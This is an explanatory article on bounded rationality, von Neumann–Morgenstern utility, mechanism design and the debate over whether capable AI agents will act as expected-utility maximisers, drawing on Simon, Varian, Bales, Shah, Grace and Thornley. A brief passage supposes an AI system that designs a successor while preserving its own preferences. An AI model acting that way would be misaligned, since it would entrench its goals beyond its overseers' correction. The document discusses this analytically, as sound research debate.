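# Bounded rationality and whether AI agents will maximise utility as game theory assumes

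## What game theory and mechanism design assume about decision-makers

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, time and computation. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, coined the term in the 1950s to describe how people and organisations choose in practice, for instance by satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, mostly assumes an ideal maximiser instead. This agent has a fixed scale of values and always picks the option that scores highest on average, however much computation that takes.

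The difference matters a great deal in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions, votes, school admissions and trade. A designer writes rules and proves that they lead to a good outcome, such as the item going to whoever values it most, or no pupil losing a school place to someone with a weaker claim to it. The proof holds only if the participants maximise utility. People often do not, and researchers disagree about whether AI agents will. Some expect capable systems to come close to the ideal, some argue that every real agent must fall short of it, and others point to errors peculiar to AI. Much of the disagreement depends on what the proofs assume. They make several separate assumptions, which vary from proof to proof.

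### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The theory starts from preferences: which of two options an agent would rather have. A lottery, in this literature, is any option whose outcomes come with known probabilities, such as a ticket that has an even chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, with each outcome x counted in proportion to its probability p:

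EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility equals dollars, the lottery above has an expected utility of 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, so a maximiser would choose it over a sure $170 but not over a sure $190. But utility need not equal dollars. Someone whose whole savings are $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. Refusing maximises expected utility if u($1,000) is greater than 0.2 × u($10,000) + 0.8 × u($0).

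The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how preferences between lotteries can give each option a numerical utility. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good to you as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The endpoints are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4 without changing any of your choices.

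This procedure assumes that you already judge lotteries by their average utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on preferences alone.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. You can rank a week in Bangkok against a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff.
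- Transitivity: an agent who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, likes C at least as much as A. If you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, you prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. People cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which means accepting a minute risk of death for a small gain.
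- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If you prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, you prefer "heads Bangkok, tails stay home" to "heads Amsterdam, tails stay home".

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are called coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences are coherent if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks every lottery the way the agent does. The proof constructs this function, starting with a utility of 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Continuity guarantees that each outcome in between is as good as some lottery between the best and worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence lets the agent swap every prize in a complicated lottery for its equivalent without liking the whole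 any more or less. Each lottery then reduces to an overall chance of getting the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose you are willing to trade A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefer A to C. Starting with A, you trade for B, then for C, then pay a little to get A back. You have A again but less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

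Independence is harder to defend. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices in which many sensible people violate it. In the encyclopedia's version, people first choose between a sure $2,400 and a lottery that pays $2,500 with probability 33%, $2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. Most take the sure thing. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many switch to the larger prize. If u($0) is 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Many people still don't want to change their answers after seeing this explained.

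The theorem puts no limit on what an agent wants, so a person who gives everything away can be as coherent as a miser. It doesn't allow comparisons of utility between people, since each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. It also takes probabilities as given, whereas a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to judge the weather. Leonard Savage extended the result to such cases in 1954, adding axioms under which an agent's choices reveal both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities. The theorem proves that coherent preferences have a utility function, but not that anyone ought to be coherent. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that theorems of this type cannot justify the rule of maximising expected utility at all.

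A defender of utility theory can also make almost any behaviour fit it by redescribing the outcomes. Someone whose preferences between holidays are circular might be said to value "Bangkok when Cardiff was on offer" differently from "Bangkok when Amsterdam was on offer", which removes the circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this threatens to leave the theory empty as a standard. The claim that a person or a machine maximises utility therefore has content only if somebody fixes the description of the outcomes before looking at the choices. Experimenters do this when they turn the axioms into tests. In *Sparks of Rationality*, for example, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) questioned several families of language models on all four axioms.

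### Computing utilities, or acting as if

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Psychological realism holds that the utility function is a real quantity inside the agent, such as strength of desire, and that the agent works with it. Formalism, which the entry associates with mid-century decision theorists and with economists today, holds that the function is only a convenient summary of the agent's preferences.

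Economists often illustrate the second reading with an expert billiard player. The player solves no equations, yet a physicist who assumes perfect calculation will predict the shots well, because someone who regularly missed would not be an expert. Economists make a similar argument about businesses. Managers may set prices by habit or rule of thumb, but firms whose habits keep profits far below the maximum lose money and eventually close, so the remaining firms behave roughly as if they had calculated how to maximise profit.

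The as-if reading is enough for a mechanism designer, since the proofs concern only what participants do. It is also easier to satisfy. If preference just means choice, an agent's preferences are automatically complete, because an agent who must choose always ends up choosing something. However, the argument from survival needs repetition and feedback. The billiard player has spent years on the same kind of table, whereas a family ranks secondary schools only once or twice, and nobody has experience of bidding in a newly designed auction.

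### Several agents at once

A formal game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a value to every combination of strategies. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected utility given that player's beliefs about the others. A dominant strategy is at least as good for a player as any alternative, whatever the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

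These ideas require very different things of the players, as a small game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) shows. Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column. Each cell lists Ann's utility first, then Bob's.

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

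Bob gets more from left than from right whatever Ann does, so a rational Bob never plays right. He needs only the payoffs in the table to work this out. Ann's bottom row is attractive only if Bob might play right, so she will drop it if she believes he is rational. In larger games the chain of beliefs gets longer. Each player has to believe that the others are rational, that the others believe this of everyone, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common belief in rationality, or common knowledge of rationality when the beliefs amount to knowledge.

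Even the whole infinite chain does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Four combinations survive here, with Ann playing top or middle and Bob playing left or centre, but only top-left and middle-centre are equilibria. Ann may play top because she expects Bob to play left, while Bob plays centre because he expects Ann to play middle. Both are rational, and both may be certain that the other is, yet each gets 1 when they could have had 3.

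Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, identified sufficient conditions for players to reach equilibrium. The simplest is that every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. If two players are unsure of each other's choices, their expectations still form an equilibrium when both know the game, know that the other is rational and know what the other expects. With three or more players, any differences in their beliefs must also come only from differences in information, and their expectations must be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, knows that everybody knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, but a designer can't rely on that.

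A player with a dominant strategy needs none of this. They only have to recognise the strategy and care about the payoff, and they can be entirely wrong about everyone else, provided the others' choices don't depend on the player's own. Defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a player convinced that the other will mirror their choice may reasonably cooperate.

### Mechanisms and truthful reports

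The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) recounts that Leonid Hurwicz, who began mechanism design in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A message might be a bid or a ranked list of schools. Each participant has private information, called a type, which in an auction is what the item is worth to them. In a direct mechanism, each participant's message is a report of their type.

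A direct mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the condition as an inequality:

uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

Here F is the rule that turns reports into outcomes, θᵢ is participant i's true type, θᵢ′ is any false report, and θ₋ᵢ is everyone else's reports. Participant i judges both outcomes by the true type, and only the report differs. The inequality must hold for every participant, every type, every false report and every set of reports from the others. A weaker version requires it to hold only on average over the others' types, according to some probability distribution. Reporting truthfully is then best for participants who believe in that distribution and expect the others to be truthful, but it may be a poor choice for anyone else.

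The revelation principle spares designers from searching through every possible set of rules. If a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. Suppose a machine stands between the participants and the original rules. Participants tell it their types, and it plays their equilibrium strategies for them. If someone could gain by lying to the machine, they could also have gained in the original mechanism by playing another type's strategy, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and by 1979 Roger Myerson and others had extended it to equilibria that depend on beliefs about other people's types. The two mechanisms are equivalent only for participants who reach the equilibrium in both. A person who would have miscalculated in the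 original might do well with the machine, or might distrust it and lie.

The principle also lets designers prove that some goals are impossible. In the Academy's example, Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade halfway between the two. If both were honest, they would trade whenever Peter valued the piano more. But Erika gains by asking for more than it is worth to her, and Peter by offering less than it is worth to him. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, then in the best equilibrium with linear strategies, an Erika who values the piano at $400 asks about $517 and a Peter who values it at $600 offers about $483. They don't trade, though a sale would have made them $200 better off in total. They trade only if Peter's value is at least $250 higher than Erika's. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983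 that without an outside subsidy, no mechanism with voluntary participation can secure every worthwhile trade. Two naively honest people would do better here than two maximisers, so departures from the ideal do not always make the designer's goals harder to achieve.

### The second-price auction

In 1961, William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction for a single item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders lose nothing by bidding what the item is worth to them. For example, a bidder who values the item at exactly 10 can do no better than bid 10, whatever the highest rival bid is.

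If that bid is below 10, say 7, a bid of 10 wins and gains 10 − 7 = 3. Any other bid above 7 also wins at the same price. A bid below 7 loses and gains nothing, so no bid does better than 10.

No bid does better than 10 when the highest rival bid is above 10, either. If the rival bid is 12, any bid below 12, including 10, loses and gains nothing. A bidder who bids more than 12 wins but pays 12 for an item worth 10, a loss of 2.

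If the highest rival bid is exactly 10, winning means paying 10 for something worth 10, and every bid yields zero.

So 10 is at least as good as any other bid in every case, which makes it a dominant strategy. The bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, and the price they pay if they win depends only on the rivals' bids. Bidding 8 instead changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 13 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 13, and the bidder then buys at a loss. This holds whatever the bidder's attitude to risk or beliefs about the rivals.

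The argument does need the bidder to know what the item is worth and to care only about that value minus the price. The bidder must also follow the reasoning, or at least trust it. This requirement has led theorists to a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, under which the advantage of bidding honestly is easier to see. A designer who relied on Nash equilibrium alone would get a weaker guarantee from the same auction. Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and 6. If the first bids 0 and the second bids 20, neither can gain by changing only their own bid, yet the bidder who values the item less wins it and pays nothing.

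### Deferred acceptance

Schools and hospitals usually cannot auction their places. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for allocating such places in 1962, and many school systems now use a version of it. Students submit ranked lists of schools, and each school has its own priority order for students. In the student-proposing form, each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists. Schools compare these new applicants with the students they have kept, and may reject students they kept earlier. The process stops when no rejected student has a school left to try.

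Take three schools with one place each, and three students with these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | West |
| Ben | North | South | West |
| Cleo | South | West | North |

North gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo. South gives priority to Ana, then Cleo, then Ben. In the first round, Ana and Ben apply to North and Cleo applies to South. North keeps Ben and rejects Ana. In the second round, Ana applies to South, which rejects Cleo because Ana has higher priority. Cleo then applies to West, which has a free place. Ben ends up at North, Ana at South and Cleo at West.

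Ana lost nothing by trying North first, because South had only provisionally accepted Cleo. If first-round acceptances had been final, South would have been full by the time Ana applied, so she would have had to weigh the appeal of North against the risk of ending up at West. Under deferred acceptance, playing safe can only hurt a student. If Ben had preferred West, Ana would have got into North by listing her true preferences, but listing South first to be safe would have left her at South. The general proof is longer because one student's application can displace another, who then displaces someone else, and the chain may come back to the first student. Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, published proofs that a truthful list is a dominant strategy for students, though this is not guaranteed for schools.

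### The first-price auction

If winners of the sealed-bid auction must instead pay their own bids, bidders no longer have a dominant strategy. The bidder who values the item at 10 now gains nothing by bidding 10. A lower bid earns more if it wins but wins less often, so the best bid depends on how rivals bid.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and thinks a single rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A bid of b wins with probability b/10 and gains 10 − b if it wins, so the expected gain is b(10 − b)/10, which is largest at b = 5. If the bidder instead thinks the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 10, the expected gain from a bid in that range is (b − 6)(10 − b)/4, and the best bid is 8. Only the bidder's belief about the rival differs between the two cases.

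Game theory uses equilibrium to predict what people will do when each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, care only about average profit, and each knows that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. Each does best by bidding half their value if the other does the same. With five bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to four fifths of the value. The two-bidder case also illustrates the revelation principle. If a machine asked both bidders for their values and submitted half of each as their bids, telling the truth would be an equilibrium, but only if the bidders had correct beliefs about each other. A bidder who expected the other to lie to the machine would have reason to reconsider telling the truth.

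### Assumptions that can fail separately

"Rational participants" therefore covers at least four assumptions, and a participant can meet some of them and fail others.

- Stable preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns one ranking at one moment. If a bidder's value is 10 under one description of the item and 13 under another, even a strategy-proof auction has no single truth to elicit.
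- Correct beliefs. First-price bidding depends on them and second-price bidding does not, which is why designers prize dominant strategies.
- Enough computation. An honest report can itself be hard work: in an auction of 20 radio licences that bidders may combine as they like, there are 1,048,575 possible packages to value.
- Understanding of the rules. A bidder who mistakes a second-price auction for a first-price one may bid 5 for an item worth 10, lose to a bid of 7 and forgo a gain of 3, with preferences, beliefs and arithmetic all in good order.

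## The case that capable AI agents will act as utility maximisers

Software might meet these assumptions better than people do. A program can value a million packages of radio licences, more than a person would have the patience for, and its developers can give it the full auction rules. Economists and computer scientists who hoped to use mechanism design for software have held similar views since at least the 1990s. Some AI safety researchers later made a similar prediction for a different reason. They argued that an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function will give up things it values and get nothing in return, and that a sufficiently capable agent won't let this happen.

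### Machina economicus

Economists call the ideal maximiser homo economicus. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, describe AI research as an attempt to build one, because it aims to create an agent that perceives the world and acts to advance specified goals. They call this new species machina economicus. If AI research succeeds, or comes close enough for the theory to be useful, economists' theories of how to design markets and other institutions may apply better to AI agents than to people. The best rules for AI agents might also differ greatly from those that suit people. On this view, experiments with human subjects could matter less. For example, a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety skipped two sections of a paper that covered such experiments, describing them as minimally relevant without saying why.

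The idea was about twenty years old by then. Wellman (1995) pointed out in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who builds a system out of many software agents faces the mechanism designer's problem of finding rules under which rational agents produce a socially desirable result. The economist Hal Varian (1995) made the same connection in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*. He conceded that critics were right to say game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of people, but thought this view might suit software agents, which would presumably compute much better. He credited the point to Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, whose book *Rules of Encounter* had appeared in 1994.

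Varian also described a generalised version of the second-price auction. Each bidder reports a value for every possible allocation, and a central computer finds the allocation with the highest total value. Suppose a seller has three identical units, and the first bidder values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, while the second values them at 9, 7 and 6. The best allocation gives two units to the first bidder and one to the second, for a total of 18 + 9 = 27. Each bidder then pays the value that the other loses because of their presence. Without the first bidder, the second would have had all three units, worth 22, instead of one unit worth 9, so the first bidder pays 13. Without the second bidder, the first would have had 23 instead of 18, so the second pays 5. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy, as in the single-item case. With three identical units, each bidder only has to state three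 numbers, but with many different items the list of values soon becomes too long for a person to fill in.

Varian also noted that agents can reveal their owners' price limits. A purchasing agent has to know the most its owner would pay, and a seller who learns that figure can charge exactly that. A selling program that accepts any offer above its owner's minimum price reveals that minimum through its behaviour, because a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in tiny steps until the program accepts. The buyer then gets the item for barely more than the minimum, even though the program followed its instructions perfectly. Fast and accurate calculation therefore isn't enough to make an agent a maximiser, because its strategy has to be good as well. A mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy avoids both problems within a single sale, though Varian warned that records of past behaviour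 would help sellers estimate what a buyer will pay.

Parkes gave some examples in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with Harvard's engineering school. Advertisers tell a search engine their budgets and goals, and its software works out how to meet them, much like the machine in the revelation principle that plays everyone's strategy for them. Researchers had also just produced a program that played one form of two-player poker essentially perfectly. But that had taken decades of work on a restricted game, and Parkes expected perfect rationality to stay out of reach in many complex settings. Machina economicus might need its own economic theories. So the claim is that AI agents will come closer to the ideal than people do, and it rests mainly on their developers wanting them to.

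### The coherence argument

The second route to the prediction depends less on what developers want. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits the idea to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who developed it. It concerns AI systems that can do scientific, economic and political work roughly as well as people can. In Bales's reconstruction, it goes like this:

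1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, someone can offer the agent a series of trades that it will accept and that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Highly capable AI agents will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Therefore, highly capable AI agents will satisfy the axioms, and so will act as if they maximise expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps us predict what they will do.

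The conclusion in line 3 doesn't depend on line 4, but without line 4 it would be of little use to anyone.

The standard example is the money pump used to defend transitivity. In it, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash.

| Trade | Agent now holds | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 10 |
| Gives A and 1, gets C | C | 9 |
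| Gives C and 1, gets B | B | 8 |
| Gives B and 1, gets A | A | 7 |

The agent wanted every one of these trades, but it is now back where it began, except 3 poorer. No utility function fits its preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

The loss matters only if the agent cares about the money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the example of an agent that wants apples, pears and quinces. The agent can buy fruit with money, so wasting money leaves it with less fruit than it could have had.

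Bales notes that developers put enormous effort into making AI systems more competent. They keep the systems that do well, discard the rest, and use AI to help build better ones. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this work should tend to remove them. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. A trading agent rewarded for the money it has at the end of the day will earn less reward each time it trades in a circle, so training will discourage the habit.

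### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that acting as if you maximise expected utility is compatible with doing anything at all. Picture a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let π(h) be the action that the robot takes after h. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

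u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

A twitching robot gets the highest possible utility at every moment if its utility function rewards whatever it does. We can construct such a function for any other robot too. If a twitching robot and a ruthless trader both maximise expected utility, then knowing that a future AI system will do so doesn't help predict which of them it will resemble.

The trick also lets the victim of a money pump count as rational. Bales points out that an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may want something different at each step. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted a few days in Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited them.

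As with the redescribed holidays, the remedy is to limit in advance what the utility function can depend on. Bales agrees, but points out that this makes the coherence argument less attractive. Its appeal was that it seemed to predict the behaviour of unfamiliar machines from almost no assumptions. With this limit, it needs assumptions about the machines' preferences, which are hard to justify for systems that don't exist yet.

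Mechanism designers routinely make such an assumption. The proof for the second-price auction assumes that a bidder cares only about the item's value minus the price. Suppose a bidding program cares only about submitting the number 7. Its preferences are coherent, but if its owner values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 8, the owner misses a gain of 2. The proof applies only if the program has coherent preferences about goods and money.

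Grace replies that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more probable without ruling any out. Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. If the twitching robot has preferences that twitching doesn't serve, and can notice this and change, it has a reason to stop.

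Grace describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for evenings only, when the program could have kept the ordinary membership for $5. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of events. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. That gives the program, or whoever built it, a reason to make the weights consistent.

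Grace also expects that, in practice, agents that become more coherent will mostly keep their original aims and pursue them with less waste. For example, an agent might be indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. A more coherent version of it would probably value a red ball at about twelve blue ones. It is very unlikely to start caring about buying red and blue balls in some exact sequence, although that would be equally coherent.

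I think this is compatible with Shah's point, which was only that the axioms can't prove that developers will build agents with goals.

The reply assumes that an agent has preferences separate from its behaviour, and Grace admits that it isn't obvious what those preferences would be inside a machine.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the claim that every violation of the axioms is exploitable. He reviewed the "coherence theorems" that supporters of the coherence argument often cite as proof that an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them proves it. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one way that the agent cares about and worse in none. The gym program's purchases are an example.

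The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's extension of it don't involve trades or losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, but this doesn't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument, since it links undominated policies to expected utility. However, it assumes the completeness and transitivity of preferences, two of the axioms that the coherence argument is supposed to establish. Shah thought Thornley was reading informal summaries of the theorems too strictly, but agreed that the theorems need this assumption.

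Completeness is the weakest assumption. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg (A) and your long-lost wedding album (B). If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg (A+) would make you prefer it to the album. For most people it wouldn't, so they have a gap in their preferences rather than indifference. They prefer A+ to A, but have no preference between B and either of them.

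No utility function can represent these preferences. If u(B) is lower than u(A+), the function implies that you prefer A+ to B. Otherwise, u(B) is at least u(A+), and so higher than u(A), which implies that you prefer B to A. You don't have either preference.

An agent with this gap can end up worse off after two trades. It starts with A+, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no objection, so it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has A, although it could have kept A+, so its strategy was dominated. Unlike the agent with circular preferences in the earlier money pump, which wanted every trade, this agent was only willing to trade and could have refused either offer without going against any preference.

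Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent can keep A+ or swap it for B, but once it has swapped, it cannot accept A.

If an agent can look ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, the rule prevents the loss without ever forcing the agent to refuse something it wants. Suppose the agent did prefer A to B. Since it also prefers A+ to A, it would prefer A+ to B. Knowing which trades were coming, it would see that giving up A+ could only lead to something worse, so it would never make the first swap. Agents that can't look ahead may still lose out, but Thornley blames that on their ignorance and not on the gap.

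An agent that follows the rule can look a lot like a maximiser. If it trades A+ for B and then refuses A, its choices match those of an agent that ranks B first, A+ second and A third. The difference shows up only over repeated trials. In a new trial, the agent might keep A+ when offered B, or pick A over B. An experimenter who pooled the results would find that it treats B as interchangeable with A+ and with A, but always takes A+ over A.

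This may be why Bales and Thornley disagree. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds, and explains that the two have different aims. Bales wants a model that predicts how AI systems behave, while Thornley asks whether they really decide by maximising expected utility. Mechanism designers mostly need a predictive model. But if a school-choice system requires a full ranking, an agent with incomplete preferences will submit one, and the order of some schools on the list may be arbitrary.

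The money pump for circular preferences still works, because it involves only strict preferences. But an agent without circular preferences can lack a utility function, as the egg and the album show. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives more careful money-pump arguments, but those for transitivity and independence assume completeness.

### Pressure without a guarantee

Bales raises a different objection to the claim that all violations are exploitable, which is that nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk or any smaller one. The payments may seem excessive, but each one reduces the agent's risk, so it isn't certain to lose anything by its own standards. Bales suggests that theorists could drop continuity or assume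 it for convenience, so the lack of a money pump does limited damage to the argument.

The claim that capable agents will avoid exploitation is harder to defend. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are coherent. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
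|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol choose Z over X. In principle, a trader could repeatedly take money from this board by charging it for each swap to the option it prefers. Firms continue to vote this way, which suggests that the danger is small in practice or that voting has advantages that outweigh it.

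Bales thinks something similar could be true of AI. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences and have the goods the agent wants. Someone with bad intentions usually has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or better information, and these work on coherent agents too. Making an agent's preferences consistent also takes effort that could have gone into making it better at finance, and exact maximisation can take an impossible amount of computation.

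An AI system that designs its own successor might have another reason to keep its preferences unchanged. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor with coherent preferences that ranks A above C. The successor will give up resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands, but finds a weaker version plausible, in which competition and training will push AI agents towards behaving like maximisers, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Auctions and trading fit that description unusually well because they are repeated, involve money and attract people who look for other participants' mistakes. The weaker claim may therefore be more useful to a market designer than to someone trying to predict everything an advanced AI system will do.

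AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion and lists what must happen before an agent corrects inconsistent preferences. The agent must detect the inconsistency, which is difficult if it involves many preferences together. The likely loss must be large enough for the agent to act on. The agent must then respond by repairing its preferences rather than accepting the loss, and it must be able to change them. Developers can make the repair instead, though they may care more about getting the system to share their own preferences than about coherence for its own sake. AI Impacts adds that, for all anyone knows, the pressure towards coherence is often too weak to matter. Grace points out that people still violate independence in Allais's choices, after hundreds of thousands of years in which evolution and culture could have corrected this.

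### What the view predicts

If capable agents are under pressure to become maximisers, their departures from the ideal should shrink as their capability grows. Experimenters can check this by fixing the descriptions of the outcomes, giving the same choices to weaker and stronger models, and counting each model's departures. Bales's version also implies that the improvement should be greatest where mistakes are common and serious. For example, a model might stop overpaying in auctions long before it chose consistently between hypothetical holidays.

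The tests need to measure skill at a task separately from the stability of preferences. A model could bid perfectly once told what an item is worth, as some reasoning models nearly do, and still value the item differently whenever its description changes. Perfect bidding would support Parkes and Wellman's hopes for mechanism design, but the coherence argument also predicts that preferences will become more stable.

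Greater intelligence may also make agents less coherent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people violate. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and can have preferences about all of them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. If this effect is stronger than the pressure from training and competition, violations will hold steady or increase as models improve.

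## The case that every real agent must fall short of the ideal

An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still choose badly. A chess player who only wants to win has consistent preferences, but still has to find a winning move before time runs out. The ideal maximiser always finds it. Real agents have limited time and equipment, so on hard enough problems they will sometimes miss the best option, and making their preferences more consistent won't help. Simon argued this about people and organisations in the 1950s, and computer scientists have since extended it to machines.

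### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described what the maximising model requires of anyone making a choice. They must be able to specify everything that might follow from each option, which leaves no room for unforeseen consequences. They must rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. They must also know which outcome each option will produce, or at least how likely each outcome is. Simon knew of no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity, or that they could.

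Simon suggested that people simplify the problem by dividing outcomes into those that meet their aspiration level and those that don't. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller would rather have $25,000, but doesn't need to work out how likely such an offer is. In a second paper, in 1956, Simon called this satisficing and argued that people and animals generally satisfice rather than optimise.

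People raise their aspiration levels when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are hard to find, so the search normally ends. A more persistent person might keep the same aspiration level and look for options they hadn't considered.

Satisficing also works when goals have no common measure, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. A maximiser needs to know how much salary a better climate is worth, but a satisficer can set a minimum for each goal and take the first job that meets them all. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album could choose this way without ever ranking them.

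Simon tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that the next eight moves by each player could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He looked for a move that might lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and tried another move if he found a good defence. This way, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The method finds a good move, though not necessarily the best one, and it depends on the player recognising enough won positions.

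### When satisficing is also optimal

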